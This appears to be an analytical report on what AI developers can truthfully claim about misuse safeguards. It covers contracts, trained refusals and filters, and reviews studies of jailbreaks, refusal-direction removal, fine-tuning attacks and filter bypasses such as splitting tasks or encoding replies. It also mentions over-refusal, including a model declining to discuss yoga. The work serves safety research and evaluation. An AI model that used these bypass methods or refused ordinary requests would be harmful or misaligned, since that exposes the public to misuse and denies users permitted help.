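The majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Refusals or filters can cause this, but a contract term can't. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The two prohibitions gave Anthropic a right to object if it learned of a breach, but no way to detect or prevent one. They lasted only as long as the customer was willing to accept them.

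OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of War on February 27. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, runs and updates the filters itself, and involves its own security-cleared staff. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

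The contract is less categorical. It allows "all lawful purposes", which The Decoder, a technology news site, said leaves plenty of wiggle room. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Department to today's laws and policies even if they change. The published excerpt gives a date for the directive on testing autonomous weapons but includes no date in the clause on human control.

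On March 2, OpenAI added surveillance terms that cover commercially acquired personal data, the gap Amodei had described. The terms prohibit "deliberate" tracking and bar the system from being "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance. A dispute over a breach could therefore depend on what an official intended, which usage records may not show.

Asked whether the Department could use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, OpenAI answered that it was "confident that this cannot happen". OpenAI bases this confidence on filters, cloud deployment, the contract and existing law, so it is not claiming that the models are incapable of these uses. For weapons, it relies largely on cloud deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which the agreement does not allow. Keeping the model in the cloud would not rule out a weapon that takes instructions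 from it over a network.

OpenAI is still better placed than Anthropic was, since it can look for breaches itself. The work is classified, so the public has to trust what OpenAI reports. If OpenAI found a breach, it could terminate the contract, and the Department could then try the same thing with another supplier's model.

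## Claims that rest on trained refusals

A trained refusal is part of the model, unlike a contract term, so it also applies to customers the developer knows nothing about and in copies running on other people's computers. A developer can measure and publish how often a model refuses a kind of request. But even a perfect refusal rate doesn't support a claim that the model is unable to comply, because the knowledge it would need is still in the weights.

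### How developers train a model to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained does not routinely refuse requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the base version of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of 330 harmful requests. The version Meta had trained to refuse gave almost none.

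After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests in two stages. They first show it example answers that include such refusals, then reward it for refusing in its own words.

OpenAI has since changed what it rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method behind GPT-5. OpenAI first trains the model to reason about its written policy, then rewards helpful answers and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to their severity. Older training taught the model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a model trained the new way can explain a sensitive subject in general terms and leave out the details someone would need to act on it. In OpenAI's comparison with an earlier model, o3, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and its remaining failures were less severe. The change makes refusals harder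 to count, because a tester now has to judge whether a partial answer gave away too much.

### Why the knowledge stays in the weights

In both stages the reward depends only on what the model writes, so the training can succeed completely without removing any knowledge. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied how fine-tuning affects existing abilities in models simple enough to inspect. In one experiment they built a model to count how often one letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In many of the new strings, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

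Fine-tuning usually produced a thin addition of this kind on top of the old ability. When the researchers disabled a few parts of the model or briefly trained it on its original task, the old ability came back. They saw a similar recovery in language models trained on simple children's stories. Counting letters is very different from knowing chemistry, so the study left open how far the result applied to refusals in large chat models.

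*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, November 2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on the WMDP questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, asking each question once in open form and once with four answers to choose from. Llama refused many of the open questions and Qwen refused fewer, but neither refused more than a handful of the multiple-choice versions. Both models also chose the correct answer about as often on questions they tended to refuse in open form as on questions they never refused.

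The researchers found that Llama settles on an answer letter within a few layers, and the activity that normally leads to a refusal does not build up. When they disabled the components that drive the choice of letter, the estimated probability of a refusal rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. The effect was weaker in Qwen, and both models are small. Still, the behavioural result is clear enough to affect how one reads a WMDP score, which measures knowledge and is a poor guide to whether the model would refuse the same question in conversation.

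### What a refusal looks like inside a model

Qi and colleagues found that much of the effect of refusal training was in the first few words of a reply. The refusal-trained Llama 2 began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base version, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to 2.1 percent. Conversely, if a refusal-trained model's reply already contained the opening words of a harmful answer, the chance that it would continue that answer rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

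Qi and colleagues trace shallow refusals, which depend mostly on a reply's opening words, to both stages of training. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start to help and then stop halfway. And a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have written after a different opening. They showed that training on replies that begin badly and then recover makes refusals more robust. Newer methods go further, and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports one that suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, with much of the gain well past the opening words. Shallow refusals therefore result from particular training methods, and developers can reduce the problem.

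Researchers also studied the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, and a consistent pattern in those numbers, called a direction, can correspond to a concept. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one direction that controlled refusals in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Erasing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities, as one would expect if refusals are largely separate from knowledge.

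*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes two papers from 2025 that complicate earlier accounts of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that models recognise harmful requests and refuse them through separate mechanisms, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model's internal activity still marks the request as harmful.

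*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 groups of requests that a model might turn down, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The groups had clearly different directions in the model's activations, but strengthening any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Erasing the safety direction left some refusals of other kinds in place, but a direction built from all 11 groups suppressed refusals broadly. A "single direction" is therefore too simple a description of refusal, but someone who holds the weights can still switch off most refusals without retraining the model.

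### How well refusals hold up against jailbreaks

Most attackers cannot edit a model's weights and must rely on prompts. In 2026 a researcher tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Where possible, each model answered the requests twice, once with its reasoning (the working-out it writes before a final answer) turned off or down and once with it set to high. The researcher counted a failure only when a grading model gave the harmful answer full marks.

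Most models failed less often when they reasoned. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed on 99.4 percent of the requests (178) without reasoning and 23.5 percent (42) with it. Its successor, Kimi K3, failed on about 20 percent without reasoning and none with it. K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning at least 86 percent of the time.

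Earlier Gemini and Grok models were exceptions to the pattern that reasoning helps models resist harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more resistant with reasoning on, and it used the extra steps to make its harmful answers more detailed. Where reasoning does help, the customer can often turn it off. A developer that relies on the better result measured with reasoning on must keep it on, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

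The study tried a single jailbreak, once per request, so a different attack might still work on a model that scored zero. Several recent Anthropic models scored zero, but filters probably contributed to that. Filters probably also contributed to the best results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), where the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak ranged from $58 for one model to more than $14,000 for two others.

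The UK AI Security Institute has the longest public record of such attacks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but that the time needed was rising. The institute measured how long an expert needed to get two models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute credits better safety training, filters and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so refusals account for only part of the gain.

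Progress was also uneven across subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, the institute's Xander Davies said that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Showing that a model strongly resists jailbreaks in biology therefore gives a developer little basis for claiming that it cannot help with cyberattacks.

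A developer also cannot assume that its next model will be more resistant just because it is more capable. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the improvement in robustness to deliberate work by developers. Reasoning appears to be a partial exception, although the Gemini results suggest that models must also be trained to use it for safety.

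Attackers sometimes don't need a jailbreak. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article, reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorist use of technology. The group sent 27 models one-off requests for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Only 57 percent were full refusals. Another 15 percent opened with a warning or refusal but then supplied the content, so a tester who counts phrases such as "I can't help" would record many of them as refusals.

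Refusal rates again varied by subject. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. When the user's stated purpose was research rather than causing harm, compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent, although the technical content was the same. Two of the 27 models had already had their refusals removed, which slightly lowers the overall refusal rate.

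### Why a fixed list of prompts is weak evidence

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, put harmful requests directly to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and it refused every one. When they tried three kinds of attack, the model complied with 98 to 100 percent of the requests in every subject. One attack took about 15 minutes, because someone had already published it for an older DeepSeek model and it worked unchanged. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could have truthfully claimed that the model declined at least 990 of 1,000 plainly worded requests, but a customer would have learned almost nothing from that claim about how the model responds to attackers.

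A list of prompts gives an average over wordings that the tester chose. An attacker needs only one wording that works, and can keep trying. Suppose a model gives way on 1 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63 percent after 100 attempts and over 99 percent after 500. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse a particular request every time, in which case repeating it gains nothing. On the other hand, an attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt, so the odds can improve much faster than the formula suggests.

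Even if a model refuses in all 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That bound applies only to prompts like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for prompts unlike them. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse it on as many requests as they like and share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

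Developers can produce better evidence by letting skilled people attack the model, adapt their methods as they go, and report how long they took to succeed. "Our red team needed seven hours" is more useful to a customer than "our model refused 99.8 percent of requests", if the developer also says how skilled the team was and what access it had. Even so, the result soon goes out of date. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated wherever determined people keep trying.

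### Fine-tuning that removes refusals

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a model learned in training. In a 2023 preprint, researchers reported doing this to GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples. Qi and colleagues later tracked such an attack step by step on Llama 2, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 100 harmful examples, and after only six updates to the weights, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The largest changes were in the first few words of its replies, which helps explain why so little training was enough.

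A developer that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples that customers upload. That stops crude attempts, but researchers have got past it repeatedly:

- In October 2025, *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reported an attack that defeated two data filters and two training methods designed to preserve refusals. The model performed as well as before on ordinary tasks.
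- In January 2026, *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) described weakening refusals with harmless examples. The researchers evaluated the attack on 16 models, including two Gemini models and one GPT model whose weights are private.
- In May 2026, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) reported success on 59 percent of harmful requests with GPT-4o and 70 percent with GPT-4.1, after training on harmless-looking data through OpenAI's own service. Each attack cost less than $2.

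These GPT models were well behind OpenAI's best by then, so the figures may not apply to newer models. The weakness in screening probably does apply to them, because a check for harmful content will find little when every example is harmless. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also ran its own tests, reaches the same conclusion. Its results suggest that models that start with stronger safety training may keep more of their refusals.

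Customers can also remove refusals by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical records may end up with one that refuses far fewer harmful requests. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that copies the original model's refusal direction into the weights of the fine-tuned one. Attackers also use refusal directions to remove refusals.

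A developer's published refusal rate applies only to the version it tested. To extend the claim to versions that customers have fine-tuned, the developer would have to rerun the tests on each one. The developer of a closed model can do this because the fine-tuned copies stay on its machines.

### Open-weight models without refusals

People who have a model's weights can fine-tune it without the developer screening their training data. Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive further training, but these may not withstand other attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested two such defences and got past them without any fine-tuning. A developer can also recommend extra instructions to run with its model, but anyone running the model can leave them out. In Arditi and colleagues' tests, a version of Llama 2 70B with its refusal direction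 removed complied with 4.4 percent of harmful requests with Meta's default instructions and 62.9 percent without them.

*Guardrails Under Test* cites a case in which fine-tuning on one graphics card, for under $200, cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model to about 1 percent. It also cites the removal of refusals from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Removing refusals can damage a model's performance, and the outcome is less certain for the largest models. But Arditi and colleagues saw little damage in the models they tested, so a developer shouldn't rely on such damage as a safeguard.

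Most people who want a model with its refusals deliberately removed can download one. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Until November 2025, people published about 89 a month. Then a free tool reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

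Other users compress and repost each original model 2.4 times on average, often under different accounts, so deleting the original achieves little. 10a Labs found 12,360 repositories in total, including copies, merged models and training datasets. It also found 1,643 applications built to use or recommend these models, a quarter of which it classed as explicitly malicious.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 such models, using its own definition, and reports that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5 percent of them. Users also no longer need suitable hardware to run one. On August 31, 2026, a startup released a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model published earlier that month, with its refusals removed, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup still blocks some content, such as text about child sexual abuse, so the company selling the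 model now decides what to refuse, rather than the model's developer.

Some of the demand for models stripped of their refusals is legitimate. Security researchers want help that ordinary models decline to give, and police may want to simulate an attack, as experts told NPR for *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he objects to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable. Because there are so many stripped models, a claim about an open-weight model's refusals applies only to the files the developer published, and many users will run a different version.

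### What refusals are good for

Refusals stop people who ask once and give up, who may be a large share of those who would misuse a model. Someone who is angry, curious or drunk and types a harmful request into a chatbot may never look for a jailbreak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's perfect record on direct requests is valuable against such people, but not against a patient attacker. Refusals are also cheap, because a developer trains them once and doesn't have to run a second model to check every request. They come with the weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model and doesn't modify it still gets them.

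A refusal can depend on context, unlike a simple block on a subject. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose in order to avoid one should get an answer, and the model can use the rest of the conversation to decide. But a model usually can't check what it has been told. In the terrorism tests, changing only the stated reason caused the jump from 17 to 42 percent. Training a model to ignore stated reasons would make it less useful to honest researchers, and training it to refuse more often could bring back the yoga problem. Developers must choose where to draw the line, and their choices differ. In the 23-model study, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked directly, mostly on the ground that the information was well-documented public knowledge. A claim that a model "refuses dangerous requests" therefore can't be tested until the developer says which requests count as dangerous.

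Refusals can help delay even determined attackers. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems create an "adaptation buffer", which is time for defenders to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. An attacker who needs seven hours instead of ten minutes also has more chances to make a mistake or get noticed, at least on a service that keeps records. But attackers can choose whichever suitable model has the weakest safeguards, so one developer's careful training delays them less when a rival offers similar capabilities with poor safeguards.

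A developer relying on trained refusals can at most make claims about measured behaviour. It can state that a named version, with unaltered weights and a specified reasoning setting, declines a certain share of plainly worded requests on a given subject. If it has had the model attacked, it can also report how long a team of known skill needed to find a universal jailbreak. That figure is worth little for an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the refusals or download a copy from which someone else has already removed them.

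## Claims that rest on filters around the model

A filter runs on the developer's machines, so customers can't remove it the way they can remove a trained refusal. An attacker has to get a harmful answer out of the model and then past the filter, so a good filter supports a stronger claim than refusals alone. But the claim is about the whole service, meaning the model together with its filter.

### How a request passes through the filters

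Anthropic protects Claude Opus 5 against cyber misuse with a filter in two stages. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the model's internal activity, which Anthropic runs on all traffic. A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the list of numbers that a layer of the model produces, multiplies each number by a fixed value and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the model's numbers, which change with every conversation. The developer finds the w's and b by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, and these values then stay the same. If the score passes a threshold, the conversation goes to the second stage.

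The probe reads internal activity that the model already computes, so running it adds almost no computation. It is also hard to evade, because an attacker has much less control over that activity than over the words of a prompt.

The second stage is a separate language model that Anthropic trained to recognise harmful exchanges. It reads the conversations the probe flags, and the system combines both outputs to decide whether to block. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive. The company trained these filters on harmful exchanges that it had altered to resemble the jailbreaks it worries about most, then kept adding attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, since these could enable widespread abuse.

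OpenAI built a similar system for GPT-5.6, a family of three models also released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a filter on the internal activity of the two larger models, Sol and Terra, can pause an answer partway through while a separate check examines it. On all three models, a fast filter picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a reasoning model, which compares them with a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. The whole system caught 94.8 percent of the biology examples and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test set.

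The filters miss almost one cyber example in five. OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the attacker has to get past the filters repeatedly. If each exchange had a 19.4 percent chance of getting through independently, three in a row would get through 0.7 percent of the time and five in a row about 0.03 percent. But the misses are not independent, because a universal jailbreak makes the filter miss one exchange after another for the same reason. Developers therefore worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about isolated misses.

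### What filtering costs

The Opus 5 design was developed from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic uses the rules to generate artificial training examples for the filters.

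Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded without filters. The first version of the system cut that to 4.4 percent, but it needed 23.7 percent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless queries. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to break it, and they found one universal jailbreak.

The first version checked requests and replies separately. Attackers got past it by splitting harmful material into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the reply looked harmless when read without the request. Some of these tricks badly damaged the model's performance, lowering its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. A developer shouldn't count that damage as an extra safeguard, because it varies widely between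 attacks. When OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best one it found barely affected the model's performance. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0 percent of CyberGym test tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it.

For the 2026 version, Anthropic replaced the separate checks with one filter that reads the request and the reply together. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers but increased computation by 50 percent. Anthropic then put a probe in front of the filter so that the filter reads only a small share of the traffic. A filter that needs half as much computation as the model adds only 1 percent if it reads 2 percent of the traffic, and Anthropic puts the finished system's overhead at about 1 percent. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless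 queries. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

Those figures are for manual attacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* described an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack cost a few hundred dollars and used hundreds of thousands of queries. The filters flagged many of those queries, so a developer has a good chance of noticing such an attack if it looks for patterns across queries, but not if it judges each conversation separately.

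OpenAI runs automated checks for unsafe patterns across conversations. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of traffic on its most capable models, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. A claim that rests on a filter is stronger if the developer explains how it would notice someone probing the filter thousands of times.

### The safety margin

Every filter lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. A high threshold might catch 90 of the harmful requests and block 500 harmless ones, while a low threshold might catch 99 and block 20,000.

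Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
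| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably an error |

The boundary between the two middle categories can move even if the filter stays the same. Anthropic treats searching for software flaws as high-risk only when other widely available models could not easily find them. As those models improve, searching for more of these flaws will count as low-risk, so a jailbreak that would have refuted Anthropic's claim may no longer refute it six months later.

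The boundary also differs between products. The filters on Opus 5 let customers look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, because that is a normal part of writing secure software. They still block the same work on compiled programs, which is more often done by attackers. The claim that "Anthropic's filters block vulnerability discovery" is therefore partly false for Opus 5, and a correct version has to name the product.

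Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every biology query. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent. People asking about their lab results should now rarely trigger the filter, though it still covers virology, toxicology and molecular design. Starting with a crude filter and refining it later let Anthropic release the model weeks or months sooner, but frustrated doctors and biology students in the meantime.

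A wide margin also affects what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic distinguishes between minor jailbreaks, which only get a request into the safety margin, narrow ones, which release one harmful behaviour, and universal ones. It classed the bypass that Amazon's researchers reported in June as minor. The distinction is reasonable, since a developer that blocks more than it needs to shouldn't have to treat every bypass as a failure. But it only helps outsiders if they know beforehand where the margin ends. Anthropic published its detailed list of categories after Fable 5 returned to service in July, so anyone who tested the model in its first days had to guess where the margin ended.

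### Where a blocked request goes

Fable 5 usually passes a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. This makes a wide margin easier for customers to tolerate, because a harmless question that triggers the filter still gets a competent reply. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved such a handoff.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Claude Opus 4.8. This fallback rate varied widely between tests, reaching 100 percent on ProgramBench, a programming test. A low score on a test like that may reflect the abilities of Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5.

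Rerouting protects the public only if the substitute model is less capable or has adequate filters of its own. By August, Anthropic was rerouting biology requests from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which Anthropic says is less capable in biology and can't help a malicious user as much. But Opus 5 had done about as well on Anthropic's automated biology tests as Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. The case for rerouting therefore depends heavily on Opus 5's own filters and on slim evidence that it does worse on long projects. A developer needs to recheck its claim about the filtered service whenever it changes the substitute, even if the filter stays the same.

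### Why two tests of GPT-5.6 disagreed

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of leading models from four companies (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

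They tested the attacks on requests for help with five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per kind of threat and kept the attacks that worked on at least half. They then ran the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and finally on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal for a kind of threat if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set.

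| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one subject. These counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed 23.6 percent of the jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, while wrongly flagging only 2.3 percent of the failures. Neither set of attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding one in cybersecurity at $24.

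The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. As with 1,000 refusals in a row, 1,000 failed attacks are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 0.3 percent, or 300,000 working attacks out of 100 million. The dollar amounts also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

The biggest gap in FAR.AI's test is that Timm and colleagues chose to leave out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something on the live system, sees what happens and adjusts. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems, but running them on every model and request would have cost too much. They therefore describe their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it has weaknesses that other developers have already learned to fix. Even after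 passing, a model may still be vulnerable to a more patient attacker.

Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, the UK AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix each problem the institute reported. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model found software flaws and developed exploits on its own. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking tests.

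Both results can be true because the two groups tested under different conditions. FAR.AI used fixed prompts, with at most a scripted follow-up, while the institute changed its attacks as it learned. FAR.AI had the same access as any paying customer, but the institute could read the monitoring model's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and it saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. FAR.AI graded chat answers, whereas the institute also tested long projects, in which the model takes many actions. FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of July 13, after OpenAI had worked to block the specific jailbreaks the institute had found.

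The difference in access favours OpenAI most. Ordinary criminals can't read the monitor's reasoning, so they would probably need longer than the institute did, though neither test measured how much longer. The repairs are less reassuring, because the institute expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. OpenAI's own automated search used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, and its best attack initially solved 10 percent of the CyberGym tasks with the safeguards running. That attack solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but this result also leaves open how a new attack would do.

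FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5, although the institute had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

Fable 5's clean result deserves similar caution. At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders seeking rewards had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but also that the institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. Anthropic hired three firms to test Opus 5. One, Trajectory Labs, completed one of the test tasks in roughly 100 hours, with prompts written for that task alone. Another, 10a Labs, found nothing in about 16 hours. Even a short search can be informative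 if the searchers are skilled, given how quickly the institute broke GPT-5.6. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreak found" should also say what the searchers could see of the filters.

### Limits that better filters cannot remove

Some weaknesses are inherent to filtering, and theorists have tried to prove how extensive they are. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made three arguments against relying on a filter that judges the meaning of text.

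The first argument draws on a classic result in computer science, that no procedure can correctly predict what every possible program will do. A filter that has to decide whether any given piece of code is harmful faces the same problem. The argument assumes that the filter must be right about all possible programs. A real filter can be useful if it is right about most of the programs people actually ask for, and it can block those it doesn't understand.

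Their second argument is that a filter can't distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one if the model can follow an instruction to write in a code that the user can read and the filter can't. This assumes that the model can use the code accurately and that the filter sees only the answer. The second assumption holds less well for Anthropic's newer filters, which also read the request and examine the model's internal activity. That activity may reveal the subject even when the text doesn't.

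The third argument, and the hardest to answer, is that a user can break a forbidden task into permitted parts, get help with each and combine the results. Ransomware, for example, needs code that encrypts files and code that sends messages over the internet, both of which are ordinary on their own. Glukhov and colleagues assume that the harmful task can be divided into harmless parts and that the attacker knows how to divide and reassemble it. Someone with no technical background may lack that knowledge, so the argument weakens a claim about novices less than one about experts. A filter with access to earlier conversations can detect some combinations, unless the attacker spreads the parts over several accounts or services.

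*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up by Glukhov, Han and colleagues, proposed measuring harm by how much a set of permitted answers reduces an attacker's uncertainty about a forbidden one. By that measure, a filter can pass every reply and still leak the answer bit by bit. The paper showed that a developer can guarantee a limit on the leak only by also withholding information that honest users want. The safety margin makes the same trade-off in practice but does not guarantee a limit.

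*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that, for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The filter has to use less computing power than the model, and the proof exploits this gap with disguised prompts that the model has enough power to decipher but the filter does not. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the model's outputs is intractable.

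These results depend on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography, and on the filter having less computing power than the model. The first result also shows only that such models exist, not that every commercial model is one. The proofs apply to filters outside the model, so Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve the model's internals. A probe partly solves this problem because it reads the results of the model's computation without having to repeat it. The impossibility proof doesn't cover probes, but no theorem guarantees that a probe will correctly classify what it reads.

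Even a perfect filter on one service would not stop an attacker from combining its model's harmless outputs with the work of another model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that was less likely to refuse them. The capable model solved the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and the weaker one did the easy but harmful parts. Together they produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts and manipulative posts far more often than either did alone. In some of the experiments the weaker model also divided up the task, so the attacker didn't need to know how.

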